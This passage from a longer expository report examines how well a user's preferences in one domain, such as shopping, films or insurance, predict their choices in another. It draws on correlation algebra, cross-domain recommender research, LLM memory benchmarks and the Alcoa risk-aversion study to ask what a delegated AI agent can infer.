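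More source data raises the observed correlation, but only up to a limit. Combining *n* equally good measures with reliability ρ gives a reliability of nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so ten times as many records would raise 0.6 to about 0.94. The observed correlation would then rise from 0.3 to 0.375. With perfect source records it would still be only 0.39, because the target measure would still be noisy. Noise in the target is partly a problem for the researcher, who has no better measure to score against. Even with no noise in either measure, the correlation would only reach its true value of 0.5. Two more years of Ruth's shopping records would help her agent learn her shopping preferences, but would not make those preferences more relevant to decisions about her knee.

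### What a correlation is worth in decisions

A correlation of 0.2 or 0.5 means little to someone deciding whether to delegate. One translation is the chance that the prediction puts a person on the correct side of the median, for example by saying that Ruth wants more cover than most people when she does. If the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, that chance is

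1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. Two such scores behave like the projections of one random point onto two lines through the origin, where the cosine of the angle between the lines is *r*. The prediction is wrong when the projections fall on opposite sides of the origin. This happens only if the point lies in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle, so the chance of a mistake is arccos(r)/π. When *r* is 0, the angle is 90 degrees and the prediction is right half the time. It is right about 56% of the time at r = 0.2, about 67% at 0.5, and only about 80% at 0.8.

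These are averages over everyone, and predictions are more accurate for people far from the average. With a correlation of 0.4, someone two standard deviations more cautious than average in the source domain has an 81% chance of being more cautious than the median person in the target domain. For someone half a standard deviation more cautious than average, the chance is 59%.

Splitting people at the median is also convenient, but real choices seldom divide them in half. Suppose nine in ten homeowners prefer the $500 deductible and only the boldest tenth would take the $2,000 one. With a correlation of 0.2, the agent should predict the $2,000 deductible only for people whose source scores are more than six standard deviations bolder than average, and almost nobody scores that high. The source data would be statistically informative but would almost never change what the agent did.

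### When carrying a preference over does harm

Let *x* be Ruth's caution in the source domain and *y* her caution in the target, both measured in standard deviations from the average person. Each then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the average of x·y is *r*. The simplest form of transfer assumes that she is exactly as unusual in the target as in the source, so the prediction for *y* is *x*. Its expected squared error is

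E(y − x)² = E(y²) + E(x²) − 2E(xy) = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r).

Assuming the user is average gives an error of E(y²) = 1. Carrying her score over unchanged is therefore worse than ignoring it whenever *r* is below 0.5. This negative transfer can occur even when the two domains are positively related and the agent has the direction right.

The remedy is to shrink the score toward the average. Predicting b·x gives an error of 1 − 2br + b². This error is smallest when *b* equals *r*, where it is 1 − r² and therefore never more than 1.

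| Correlation | Score carried over unchanged | Average person | Score multiplied by *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The second column applies to an agent that reads "Ruth is cautious" in a written profile and treats her as equally cautious about everything. At a correlation of 0.2, its errors would be 60% larger than those of an agent that had never read the profile. The errors of an agent in the last column would be 4% smaller than that same baseline.

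Shrinking is safe only if the developer knows *r*. For a positive correlation, the error exceeds 1 when *b* is more than 2*r*, so a developer whose estimate of the correlation is more than twice the true value does harm again. This could easily happen with little data. In a sample of 50 people, estimates of a true correlation of 0.2 will mostly fall between about −0.07 and 0.47, and a multiplier of 0.47 is too large. The formula gives no protection where nobody has measured the correlation, as may be the case for shopping and knee surgery.

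The same algebra shows a weakness in normalized accuracy, which treats retest consistency as a ceiling. Predicting that people will repeat their earlier answers also carries a noisy score over unchanged, and the correlation between their earlier and later answers is the question's reliability. If reliability is below 0.5, predicting the average answer for everyone gives a lower squared error. Retest consistency is then not a ceiling, and noisier questions make it easier for any model to reach.

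### Asking the person instead

An agent can often avoid the problem by asking a question in the target domain. The correlation between a single answer and the person's true position is the square root of the question's reliability, so even a very poor question, with a reliability of 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.5. Two such questions together would give 0.63. The source score from the earlier example is less informative than even one such question about insurance. With a reliability of 0.6 and a true correlation of 0.5 between domains, it correlates only 0.5 × √0.6, or 0.39, with the person's true target position.

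Many questions get much more reliable answers than that. Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which about 2,000 people each answered 37 questions from a set of 49 and answered them again about four weeks later. After subtracting the average answer to each question, the correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.612, which implies that one answer correlates about 0.78 with the person's stable position. They also estimated how much of a person's stable response to a particular question a predictor can recover, excluding any general tendency to answer high or low. An earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%, while a language model with extensive records about the person, but not that answer, recovered about 10%.

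The source data can still add information to an answer. If the errors are independent, the poor question explains 25% of the variance in a person's true position, the source score explains 15%, and the formula for two predictors gives 34% for both together. This gain may be worth having, but it shrinks as the agent asks more. A positive correlation also doesn't guarantee that the agent can ask less. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* makes this point about surveys, where a correlation between twins and people can imply theoretical savings that researchers cannot achieve with a finite sample.

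These formulas leave out the drawbacks of asking. Ruth delegates partly to avoid answering questions, and her first answer about surgery may differ from the judgment she would reach after talking to her doctor. A high retest correlation would not reveal this difference, since she could misunderstand the treatment in the same way twice.

### A language model's guess as a starting point

An agent with no target data can also begin with a guess and revise it as the user makes choices. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tested how much such a guess is worth when it comes from a language model. For train travel, they gave the model a short profile, such as a woman between 39 and 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare, and had it estimate how many Swiss francs she would pay to save an hour. They converted these estimates into the weights of a choice model, in which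 the probability of choosing option *j* is

P(j) = exp(x_j·β) / Σ_l exp(x_l·β),

where x_j lists the option's attributes, β lists the person's weights and the sum runs over all the options. The language model's estimates set the centre of a prior, a probability distribution over β before any choices are known. Each choice the person makes then updates that distribution by Bayes' rule.

The profiles contain mostly demographics, plus some habits such as the beer a person usually buys, so the study does not test transfer from one domain's choices to another's. It does measure how much data would be needed to replace a guess about a stranger. Arcanjo and colleagues used seven datasets and tested on 100 people from each. Six consist of hypothetical choices in surveys, and the seventh records real trips in London. They compared their method with an uninformed prior centred on zero and with a statistical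 model fitted to other people's choices in the same dataset. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly. In the last column, the method also used some of the person's own choices.

| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, no profile | Language model with profile | Other people's choices with profile | Language model with profile and own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
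| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 72.4 after 6 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 81.1 after 3 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 67.8 after 12 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 54.2 after 12 |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 73.3 after 3 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 73.6 after 5 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 70.9 after 11 |

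Before the person had made any choices, the language model's prior, given a profile, was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the uninformed prior. The largest gains came partly from a weak baseline. On Swiss travel and London trips, the uninformed prior favoured options with extreme attributes and so did worse than the chance levels of 35% and 25%. The method also beat AutoElicit, an earlier technique for drawing priors from a language model, on three datasets and lost to it on one. Having the language model predict choices directly, with the person's past choices in the prompt, was never significantly better than the method and was up to 18 points less accurate.

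Most of the gain came from the language model's general knowledge of trains or credit cards. Adding the profile significantly improved accuracy for Swiss travel, London trips and beer, but significantly reduced it for credit cards, by about 3 points. The credit card profiles gave only age, gender and income, and the model's inferences from them evidently did not hold for these customers.

Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many other people a developer would have to survey to predict a person's choices as well as the language model did. They scored predictions by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the option the person chose, which penalizes confident mistakes. By this measure, matching the model would take a survey of about 6 to 40 people. In plain accuracy, it would take about 6 at most, except for beer, where it would take about 65. These are tiny surveys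 for any company with customers, so the method is mainly useful for a new product or task with no data.

When asked for a plausible range for each quantity, the language model also gave ranges that were far too narrow. The researchers had to widen them about sixteenfold before the system learned from people's choices as fast as it did with a simple fixed spread. The developer has the same problem with *b* and *r*, since a prior that is too narrow gives a guess too much weight.

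People's own choices soon mattered more than the guess. For London trips, electric cars and beer, the accuracy advantage over the uninformed prior disappeared after a single observed choice. After 3 to 12 choices, the method did better on six of the seven datasets than the model of other people's choices had done at the start. Ruth's agent could probably observe that many grocery choices in a week, but she may face only one choice about her knee.

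## Whether tastes in one kind of product predict tastes in another

Recommender systems provide some of the largest tests of transfer, because few people leave a record of their decisions about surgery but millions rate films, books and kitchen equipment. These kinds of product are much closer to each other than Ruth's shopping is to her decisions about her knee, so weak transfer between them would suggest that transfer between more distant domains is less likely.

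Most of this research starts from the cold-start problem. Collaborative filtering, which most recommenders use, predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar past ratings, so it cannot work for someone who has rated nothing. If Ruth's film service began to sell books, it would have two years of her film ratings but no record of her reading. *A Comprehensive Survey on Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a newcomer to a music service whose history on a video service could make up for the missing data.

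### From film vectors to book vectors

Man, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-Domain Recommendation: An Embedding and Mapping Approach*, proposed a solution in three steps, which many later methods extend.

The system first learns vectors in each domain separately. It gives every user *i* a vector u_i and every item *j* a vector v_j, and adjusts them until the product u_i·v_j is close to each known rating r_ij. In other words, it minimizes

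Σ (r_ij − u_i·v_j)²

plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. The numbers in a film vector still mean nothing for books, so the system needs a way to convert one kind of vector into the other.

The second step uses people who have rated both films and books. The system looks for a function *f* that turns each person's film vector into something close to that person's book vector. *Diffusion Cross-domain Recommendation* (2024) gives the usual loss, which for *N* such people and squared distances is

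L_map = (1/N) Σ ‖f(u_i^film) − u_i^book‖².

In the third step, the system applies *f* to the film vector of someone who has rated no books, and multiplies the result by each book's vector to predict ratings.

An invented example with one number per person shows the arithmetic. Ana, Ben and Carla have rated both films and books, and *f* simply multiplies the film number by *m*. The value of *m* with the smallest loss is

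m = (2×1 + 1×1 + (−1)×0) / (2² + 1² + (−1)²) = 3/6 = 0.5.

| Person | Film number | Book number | Film number × 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Carla | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The loss is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. If Ruth's film number is 1.6, her predicted book number is 0.8. The system then predicts that she will rate a novel whose number is 0.5 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 stars above the average. The multiplier serves the same purpose as the shrinkage factor *b* in the previous section.

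Some systems fit *f* to ratings instead, by minimizing the average of (r_ij − f(u_i^film)·v_j)². The two losses can produce different mappings. The error of 0.5 in Ben's book number changes his predicted rating by 0.05 stars for a book whose number is 0.1, but by 1 star for a book whose number is 2. The rating loss therefore gives more weight to the errors that affect recommendations.

Man and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 users of Douban, a Chinese social network where people rate films and books. They hid all the book ratings of a tenth of the users and predicted them from those users' film ratings. Predicting the overall average rating for every book gave a root mean squared error of 0.836. With vectors of 100 numbers, a linear mapping reduced this to 0.766, and a small neural network reduced it to 0.757. The neural network's mean squared error was about 18% lower than that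 of predicting the average.

Not all of that 18% is evidence about individual taste. The overall average treats a celebrated novel and a forgotten one alike, whereas the book vectors can record that most readers prefer the first. A recommender that knew only each book's average rating would have beaten the baseline too, without knowing anything about a reader's films. Man and colleagues did not report that comparison. The three other methods they tested all transferred information between domains, so their results mainly show which way of transferring works best. (In a second experiment, they linked Netflix and MovieLens through films available on both. The users were different people, so that experiment does not bear on whether one person's tastes carry over.)

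The users whose ratings are used to fit the mapping are also unusual. The Douban users had rated an average of about 229 films and 83 books each. Man and colleagues recommend fitting the mapping only to users and items with plenty of data, because sparse records can make it less accurate. However, *Transfer-Meta Framework for Cross-domain Recommendation to Cold-Start Users* (2021) warns that a mapping learnt from a limited group of users active in both domains is biased toward that group and works less well for newcomers. If avid readers watch films differently from people who rarely read, Ana, Ben and Carla's ratings may predict Ruth's tastes poorly.

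### A separate mapping for each user

A single mapping predicts the same taste in books for everyone with the same film vector. *Personalized Transfer of User Preferences for Cross-domain Recommendation* (2021) argues that one mapping cannot capture the different ways people's tastes in two domains are related, and gives each user a separate mapping. A neural network called a meta-network takes a description of the user and produces the parameters of that user's mapping.

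Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MARCO*, set out the steps. The system summarizes the films Ruth has watched as a weighted average of their vectors,

q = Σ_j α_j·v_j,

where the weights α_j add up to 1 and are larger for films that help more with prediction elsewhere. The meta-network turns this summary into parameters, W = MLP(q; η), where MLP is a small neural network and η is the same for all users. A second small network with parameters W then converts Ruth's film vector into a vector for the new domain.

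Suppose Ruth and Tom both have a film number of 1.6, but Ruth has mostly watched adaptations of novels and Tom mostly car-chase films. The meta-network might give Ruth a multiplier of 0.8 and Tom one of 0.2, so their predicted book numbers would be 1.28 and 0.32 instead of 0.8 for both.

Ruth has her own mapping from films to books, but she has rated no books, so the system cannot observe how her tastes in the two are related. It learns η from people who have rated both, and assumes that Ruth resembles those who watched similar films. Such a mapping can represent finer differences between groups of viewers, but it cannot detect that Ruth is an exception to her group.

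Xie and colleagues also combine several sources, such as films, music and games. Their system converts each source into a vector for the target domain and takes a weighted average of the results. A separate program for each source learns that source's weight by trial and error, because a single program can credit one domain with an improvement that came from another. They attribute negative transfer to this misplaced credit and to differences in how the sources' data are distributed. The weights must add up to 1, so the system cannot disregard every source by adjusting the weights alone, although disregarding them all would sometimes be the right choice.

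### Splitting a vector into shared and specific parts

Other methods divide each user's vector into a shared part and a part specific to one domain, much like the earlier shared-component model, θ_d = λ_d·g + s_d. For films and books, *Enhancing Transferability and Consistency in Cross-Domain Recommendations via Supervised Disentanglement* (2025) suggests that the shared part might cover categories and story topics, while the specific parts cover favourite directors or authors.

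For people who are active in both domains, training pulls the shared part of a person's film vector toward the shared part of their book vector. It also makes the specific part orthogonal to the shared part, so that one does not repeat the other. Orthogonal vectors have a dot product of zero, as with (1, 2) and (2, −1), where 1×2 + 2×(−1) = 0. For a newcomer to books such as Ruth, the system can carry over the shared part, but it has no data on the part specific to books and can only assume that she is average there.

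A shared part is not evidence of a general taste. Training would align the shared vectors to some extent even if the two domains had little in common, because this lowers the loss. The aligned vectors might instead reflect how active a person is, or how much they prefer popular items. Only better predictions for individuals would show that the shared part is useful.

The published improvements can be large. *Coherence-guided Preference Disentanglement for Cross-domain Recommendations* (2024) tested DisenCDR, a method of this kind, on four Amazon categories. It measured hit rate, which is how often an item the user really chose appears among the system's top ten suggestions. DisenCDR had a hit rate of 0.246 for electronics, compared with 0.162 for NeuMF, a standard single-domain recommender. The rates were 0.288 and 0.158 for phones, 0.176 and 0.107 for sports goods, and 0.163 and 0.112 for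 clothing. But the two systems differ in more than their access to a second domain, so some of the improvement may not come from transfer. A better comparison would run DisenCDR with and without the second domain's records. Man and colleagues also warn that learning two sets of vectors takes more data, and these systems exist because data are scarce.

### Which pairs of domains help each other

Most of these studies aim to build a better recommender. Winoto and Tang (2008), in *If You Like the Devil Wears Prada the Book*, also asked whether someone who likes a book will enjoy the film of it. They looked for associations between people's preferences for related items in different domains, then tested collaborative filtering on the same cross-domain data. The two tests can give different results, because an algorithm may lack the data to exploit a strong association, or may do well without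 one by recommending films that nearly everyone enjoys. A book and its film are also an easy case for transfer because they share a plot and characters. A strong association between them would not show that a taste for one novel predicts a taste for unrelated films.

Recent results only partly support the idea that preferences transfer better between similar domains. *Breaking the Information Silo* (2026) tested a method called SPHERE on Amazon Books, the book-review site Goodreads and the video-game store Steam, using a ranking score that gives more credit when relevant items appear near the top of the list. When Amazon Books was the target, Goodreads improved the score by 13.4%, 10.6% and 9.8% with the three recommenders tested, while Steam improved it by 5.1%, 8.8% and 7.7%. When Goodreads was the target, however, Steam helped more than Amazon Books with two of the three recommenders.

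The results for Steam as a target are harder to explain by taste. With one recommender, Amazon Books improved predictions about games by 13.3%, but Goodreads improved them by only 5.4%. Both sources are about books, so if a person's reading revealed their taste in games, the two should have helped by similar amounts. The study found that the size of the improvement depended mainly on the target. Predictions for Steam were the weakest to begin with and improved most, while those for Goodreads were the strongest and improved less. *Breaking the Information Silo* concludes that companies need not limit transfer to similar platforms. But almost any additional information may help a weak recommender, in which case a large improvement is little evidence of how closely two tastes are related.

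The improvement also depends on the direction of transfer. With the same recommender, Amazon Books data improved predictions for Steam by 13.3%, while Steam data improved predictions for Amazon Books by 5.1%. If each taste were a single number, the correlation between them would be the same in both directions, so the difference would have to come from the amount and quality of the data or the strength of each baseline. Real tastes are more complicated, and an interest in one kind of game could reveal more about someone's reading than the reverse. But a difference in recommendation scores isn't enough to establish this.

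In *Measure Domain's Gap*, Wen, Luo and colleagues (2025) found both asymmetry and negative transfer in film ratings. They divided MovieLens users into young, middle-aged and senior viewers and treated each age group as a domain. Adding data from seniors made predictions for young viewers worse. Adding data from young viewers improved predictions for seniors in one of the two models tested but worsened them in the other, so whether transfer helps can depend on the algorithm. Because the domains are groups of different people, these results do not show that one person's preferences in two areas conflict.

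Some successful predictions across domains may not depend on a lasting taste. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who sees a landscape photograph in one section of an app, feels inspired to go camping, and then watches a camping tutorial in the video section. A system that linked the two would predict the video correctly by detecting a passing interest that the photograph created. Wu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, also caution that people may have distinct interests in different domains. Training a system to predict everything in one domain from behaviour in another can then make its predictions worse.

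Transfer can also affect people with no history in the source domain. Suppose that Tom rates a few books but no films. A system that learns from people who rate both may start by assuming that his tastes resemble theirs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Knowledge Transfer*, model this with Bayes' rule. Let δ be the largest probability that the system initially gives to tastes outside the range common among users of both domains, and suppose that each of Tom's own ratings can multiply the odds of such a taste by at most e^κ. After *m* ratings, the probability is at most

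r_m / (1 + r_m), where r_m = δ/(1 − δ) × e^(mκ).

If δ is 5% and κ is 0.5, two ratings can raise the probability to no more than about 13%, however unusual Tom is. Ten ratings could raise it to about 89%. Zhao and colleagues did not estimate these quantities for real recommenders, but their experiment on Amazon data fits the idea. Linking the accounts of users active in both domains made recommendations less diverse, and the loss was generally larger for people with less history in the target domain. A less diverse list may be just as accurate overall, but it could hurt newcomers with uncommon tastes the most.

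### Amazon histories and goods for the home

The test closest to Ruth's agent is *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which language models read a customer's purchase history. It uses real Amazon reviews, whereas most earlier tests of memory used invented users. *MemoryCD* tested 14 language models and six ways of supplying a user's history across 12 product categories. The simplest puts the whole history in the prompt. LoCoMo retrieves the records that seem relevant, Mem0 extracts important facts, and ReadAgent compresses the history into summaries and looks up details when needed. MemoryBank maintains a profile of the user, and A-Mem stores linked notes.

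Each model had to predict how many stars a user gave a product, rank a set of products by how likely the user was to buy them, write a title for the user's review, and write the review itself. The first two tasks are closest to delegated shopping. The writing tasks are scored by overlap with the user's own words, so a model can do well on them by imitating how the user writes.

For the cross-domain test, Zhang and colleagues found 323 people who had reviewed books, electronics, personal care products, and home and kitchen goods. They held out each person's three most recent home and kitchen reviews, 969 in all, and gave the models reviews from the other categories. For three of the models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025), they compared the effects of different source categories.

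Electronics was the most useful single source for all three. It cut GPT-5's average rating error from 0.43 stars with no history to 0.30, and Claude's from 0.9 to 0.55. The same people's book reviews helped little, and many scores were close to those with no history. Combining all three sources gave GPT-5 its best ranking scores, but its rating error was about 0.35, lower than with no history but higher than with electronics alone. The added data therefore made its rating predictions less accurate, even though the data were genuine and the model could have ignored them.

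A history from the target domain was considerably more useful. The table compares predictions about home and kitchen goods based on the three other categories with predictions based on earlier home and kitchen reviews. Rating error is measured in stars, and lower is better. The ranking score measures how well the model ordered its top three products, from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model and memory method | Rating error, other categories | Rating error, same category | Ranking, other categories | Ranking, same category |
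|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole history | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.299 | 0.610 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole history | 0.570 | 0.330 | 0.212 | 0.400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole history | 0.391 | 0.303 | 0.255 | 0.444 |
| GPT-5, LoCoMo | 0.348 | 0.268 | 0.355 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5, A-Mem | 0.316 | 0.236 | 0.239 | 0.547 |

For the three models that read the whole history, rating errors were 23% to 42% lower with same-category histories than with histories from other categories, and ranking scores were about twice as high. Retrieval, which can find relevant records only if the history contains them, widened the difference in ranking. LoCoMo raised GPT-5's ranking score from 0.610 to 0.889 when it searched earlier home and kitchen reviews, but only from 0.299 to 0.355 when it searched the other categories.

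The two sets of results come from different samples. The same-category test used 110 people with more than 500 home and kitchen reviews each, and their choices may be easier to predict than those of the 323 people in the other test. The amount of history probably does not explain the difference in results, since the average was 768 reviews in the same-category test and 973 in the other. If the samples were comparable, electronics reviews alone would have given GPT-5 about three-quarters of the reduction in rating error that home and kitchen reviews did. That would be substantial transfer, though not necessarily of taste.

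### Taste, brands and rating habits

A rating reflects more than how well a product suits someone. A common way to separate the influences is

r_ij = μ + b_i + c_j + u_i·v_j,

where μ is the average rating, b_i is how generous user *i* is with stars, c_j is how good most people think product *j* is, and u_i·v_j is how well the product fits this user's taste. Suppose Ruth gives her electronics 4.8 stars on average and Tom gives his 3.6. An agent could use those averages to predict their ratings of kettles fairly well, yet be unable to say which kettle either of them would prefer.

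Zhang and colleagues compared the histories with no history, which is a weak baseline for this purpose. They did not report the error from predicting each person's own average rating or from predicting five stars every time, and they did not give a model a different customer's electronics history. If a stranger's history had reduced the error almost as much, the model would mainly have been learning how Amazon reviewers use the scale. Claude's initial error of 0.9 stars was large enough that learning this could have reduced it considerably.

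The weak results from book histories count against this explanation. Book reviews also show how generously a person rates, so if a general rating habit were responsible, they should have helped nearly as much as electronics reviews. But rating habits may vary by type of product. Someone might give five stars to any appliance that works but only to a few favourite novels. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that electronics and kitchen goods share brands and qualities such as durability and function. A customer who trusts one maker's headphones may well like its blender, and a shopping agent could use that. But brand loyalty has no obvious counterpart in most decisions outside shopping.

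Ranking provides better evidence of taste than rating error does. When a model compares two products *j* and *k* for the same user, the difference in predicted ratings is

r_ij − r_ik = (c_j − c_k) + u_i·(v_j − v_k),

and the user's generosity cancels out. GPT-5 ranked home and kitchen goods substantially better with the pooled histories than without them, so the histories contained something useful besides rating habits. It might have been taste, but also a preferred price range, a favourite brand, or evidence that the user has a large household. These can all help an agent shop but, like the explanations for Daniel's cheap groceries, they lead to different predictions elsewhere.

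The 323 customers are also far from typical. Each has written at least 243 reviews and is active in four categories, while many pairs of Amazon categories share few customers. The transfer measured for these customers may not hold for someone who buys electronics twice a year and never writes a review. The ratings also leave out products that the customers disliked on sight, because people mostly review what they chose to buy. An agent shopping for them would have to reject those products.

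Zhang and colleagues describe their categories as ranging from entertainment to healthcare, but the healthcare records are product reviews. Customers were rating modestly priced goods they had already tried, with no doctor involved and little at stake if a purchase disappointed. An agent might correctly predict that Ruth would give a knee brace five stars but be unable to predict whether she would accept an operation.

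## Whether attitudes to risk and delay carry from one domain to another

Attitudes to risk and delay are the best-studied candidates for a disposition that spans money, health and social life. Ruth's attitude to risk, unlike her loyalty to a brand, might help an agent predict whether she would accept an operation. A person who dislikes risk in general could be wary of choosing a high deductible, having an operation or spending a weekend with near-strangers, because all three can go badly. The operation also involves delay, since it brings pain now and a benefit months later.

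### One attitude to risk or several

Standard economic models give each person a single attitude to risk, expressed as a utility function over total wealth. The function is concave, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so losing $1,000 hurts more than gaining $1,000 helps. A common choice is u(w) = −e^(−aw), where *w* is wealth and a larger *a* means a stronger aversion to risk. A person with this function who has a probability *p* of losing *L* dollars would pay at most

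ln(1 + p(e^(aL) − 1)) / a

to be rid of the risk. If *a* is 0.0001, that comes to about $105 for a 10% chance of losing $1,000 and about $170 for a 1% chance of losing $10,000, although each risk costs $100 on average. It makes no difference whether the loss would come from a car, a house or a hospital bill. An agent that worked out *a* from Ruth's car insurance could calculate what she would pay for any other cover.

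Many psychologists expect a person's attitude to risk to differ between domains. Elke Weber and colleagues developed the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Scale (DOSPERT) to measure these differences. *Beyond money* (Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which people rate how likely they would be to do each of 40 activities. The activities fall into six domains: investing, gambling, health and safety, ethics, recreation and social life. A person can score high in one domain and low in another.

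Hanoch, Johnson and Wilke (2006), in *Domain Specificity in Experimental Measures and Participant Recruitment*, recruited groups of people known for taking one kind of risk, instead of the usual university students. Wiszniewski and Liberska (2026), in *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries*, summarize the results. Extreme-sports enthusiasts were more likely than others to take recreational risks, but were not especially prone to take risks with health or money. Smokers took more health risks than non-smokers but did not differ in other domains.

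These comparisons are evidence against a single attitude to risk, but they could easily miss a weak correlation between domains. Suppose skydivers are 1.5 standard deviations bolder than average in recreation, and boldness in recreation correlates at 0.2 with boldness with money. Skydivers would then be only 0.3 standard deviations bolder than average with money, a difference that a study with small groups might not detect.

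Weber's own explanation is compatible with both positions. According to Reeck and colleagues, she holds that people differ across domains in how much risk they perceive but have a fairly consistent attitude to the risk they do perceive. An experienced skydiver who trusts the safety checks may consider the sport fairly safe, and the same dislike of risk may lead her both to check her parachute and to be cautious with her savings. If this is right, Ruth's general caution could help predict her choice about the knee, but the agent would also need to know how dangerous she thinks the operation is.

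### Six choices by Alcoa employees

The Alcoa study by Einav and colleagues used real choices by 12,752 employees rather than questionnaire answers about what people would do. In 2004 the company introduced new health, drug and dental plans and changed the prices of its short-term and long-term disability cover, so most employees had to choose again. Within each of these five kinds of insurance, the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee bore, so a preference for a particular doctor could not explain the choice of health plan. Family deductibles in the health plans ranged from zero to $3,000. The study also included a sixth decision, which was how much of their retirement contributions employees put into the two least risky funds.

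The rank correlations in the table show whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one of the six choices also did so in another.

| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.400 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.242 | 0.275 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.226 | 0.210 | 0.179 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.180 | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.593 | |
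| Retirement portfolio | 0.057 | 0.061 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

All the correlations are positive, and the average is 0.19. The most similar pairs, such as the two kinds of disability insurance, have the highest correlations. The retirement portfolio is nearly unrelated to everything else.

Correlations between choices understate the link between the attitudes behind them, because a choice among two to five options shows a person's attitude only roughly. In an extreme example from Einav and colleagues, 100 people have perfectly consistent attitudes, but at the prices offered, only the boldest person takes the risky option in one domain and only the most cautious person takes the safe option in the other. The correlation between choices in the two domains would be about 0.01.

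To reduce this problem, Einav and colleagues also estimated correlations between the underlying attitudes, assuming that these follow a normal distribution. The correlations were 0.77 for the two kinds of disability insurance, 0.55 for health and drug insurance, and 0.055 for health insurance and the retirement portfolio. By the earlier formula, short-term disability choices would predict the correct side of the median for long-term ones about 78% of the time. The retirement portfolio would do so for health insurance about 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

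Some of the link between insurance choices might come from health instead of attitude, since people who expect to be ill have reason to buy several kinds of cover. But when Einav and colleagues controlled for each employee's predicted and actual claims, the average estimated correlation fell only from 0.264 to 0.234. The link might also come partly from how people fill in forms. Employees chose all five kinds of insurance on one worksheet, and more than half took the safest option for each kind. Excluding people whose choices all matched the defaults did not weaken the correlations, but some of the remaining employees may have chosen the most generous option each time out of habit.

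### What the other choices add to demographics

Einav and colleagues next compared how well an employee's other choices and demographics predicted a given choice. The table gives the percentage of variance in each choice that the predictors explained. The third column excludes the most closely related choice from the predictors, such as drug insurance when the target is health insurance.

| Choice to predict | All other choices | Other choices without the closest | Demographics |
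|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 22.7 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Drugs | 24.3 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Dental | 10.2 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Short-term disability | 37.4 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Long-term disability | 36.8 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Retirement portfolio | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

For every kind of insurance, the other choices explained at least four times as much as demographics did, but much of that advantage came from the closest choice. Without it, the rest explained about 1.6 to 3 times as much as demographics.

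The comparison reverses for the retirement portfolio. Demographics explained 4.3% of the variance, and adding all the insurance choices and the measures of health risk raised this only to 4.6%. An agent that already knew an employee's age and pay would have learned almost nothing about their investments from their insurance. One reason may be that age affects how people invest for a distant retirement. The link was somewhat stronger among employees who seemed more attentive to their finances. For example, the estimated correlation between portfolio and health insurance choices was 0.080 among those who had adjusted their portfolio during the year and 0.047 among the rest, though both figures are very low. The more attentive employees may have more consistent attitudes, or may just make fewer mistakes when acting on them.

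The study also compared employees' health insurance choices under the old menu in 2003 and the new one in 2004. The correlation was only 0.198, no higher than many of those between different kinds of insurance. Between 2004 and 2005, when the menu stayed the same, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.9, which Einav and colleagues attribute to inertia. If Ruth has renewed the same home policy for ten years, the ten renewals in her agent's records may reflect only one decision, and even that decision may be a poor guide to what she would choose once the insurer changes its options.

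### One risk parameter per person

Einav and colleagues also asked how many employees made choices that a single level of risk aversion could explain. Each choice is compatible with a range of levels. For example, if an employee's choice of health plan implies a value between 2 and 6 on some scale and their choice of dental plan implies one between 5 and 9, any value from 5 to 6 explains both. If the dental choice instead implies a value between 7 and 9, no single value explains both.

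The model gives each domain *d* a multiplier λ_d, which is the same for all employees. A person with wealth *w* who pays a premium *p* and faces an uncertain out-of-pocket cost *c* has an expected utility of

E[u(w − λ_d·c − p)].

A multiplier λ_d below 1 means that people act as if losses in that domain were smaller than they are, perhaps because they underestimate their chance of a claim. Changing λ_d makes everyone look more or less risk averse in that domain but largely preserves the differences between people. The researchers searched for the multipliers that made the largest share of employees consistent.

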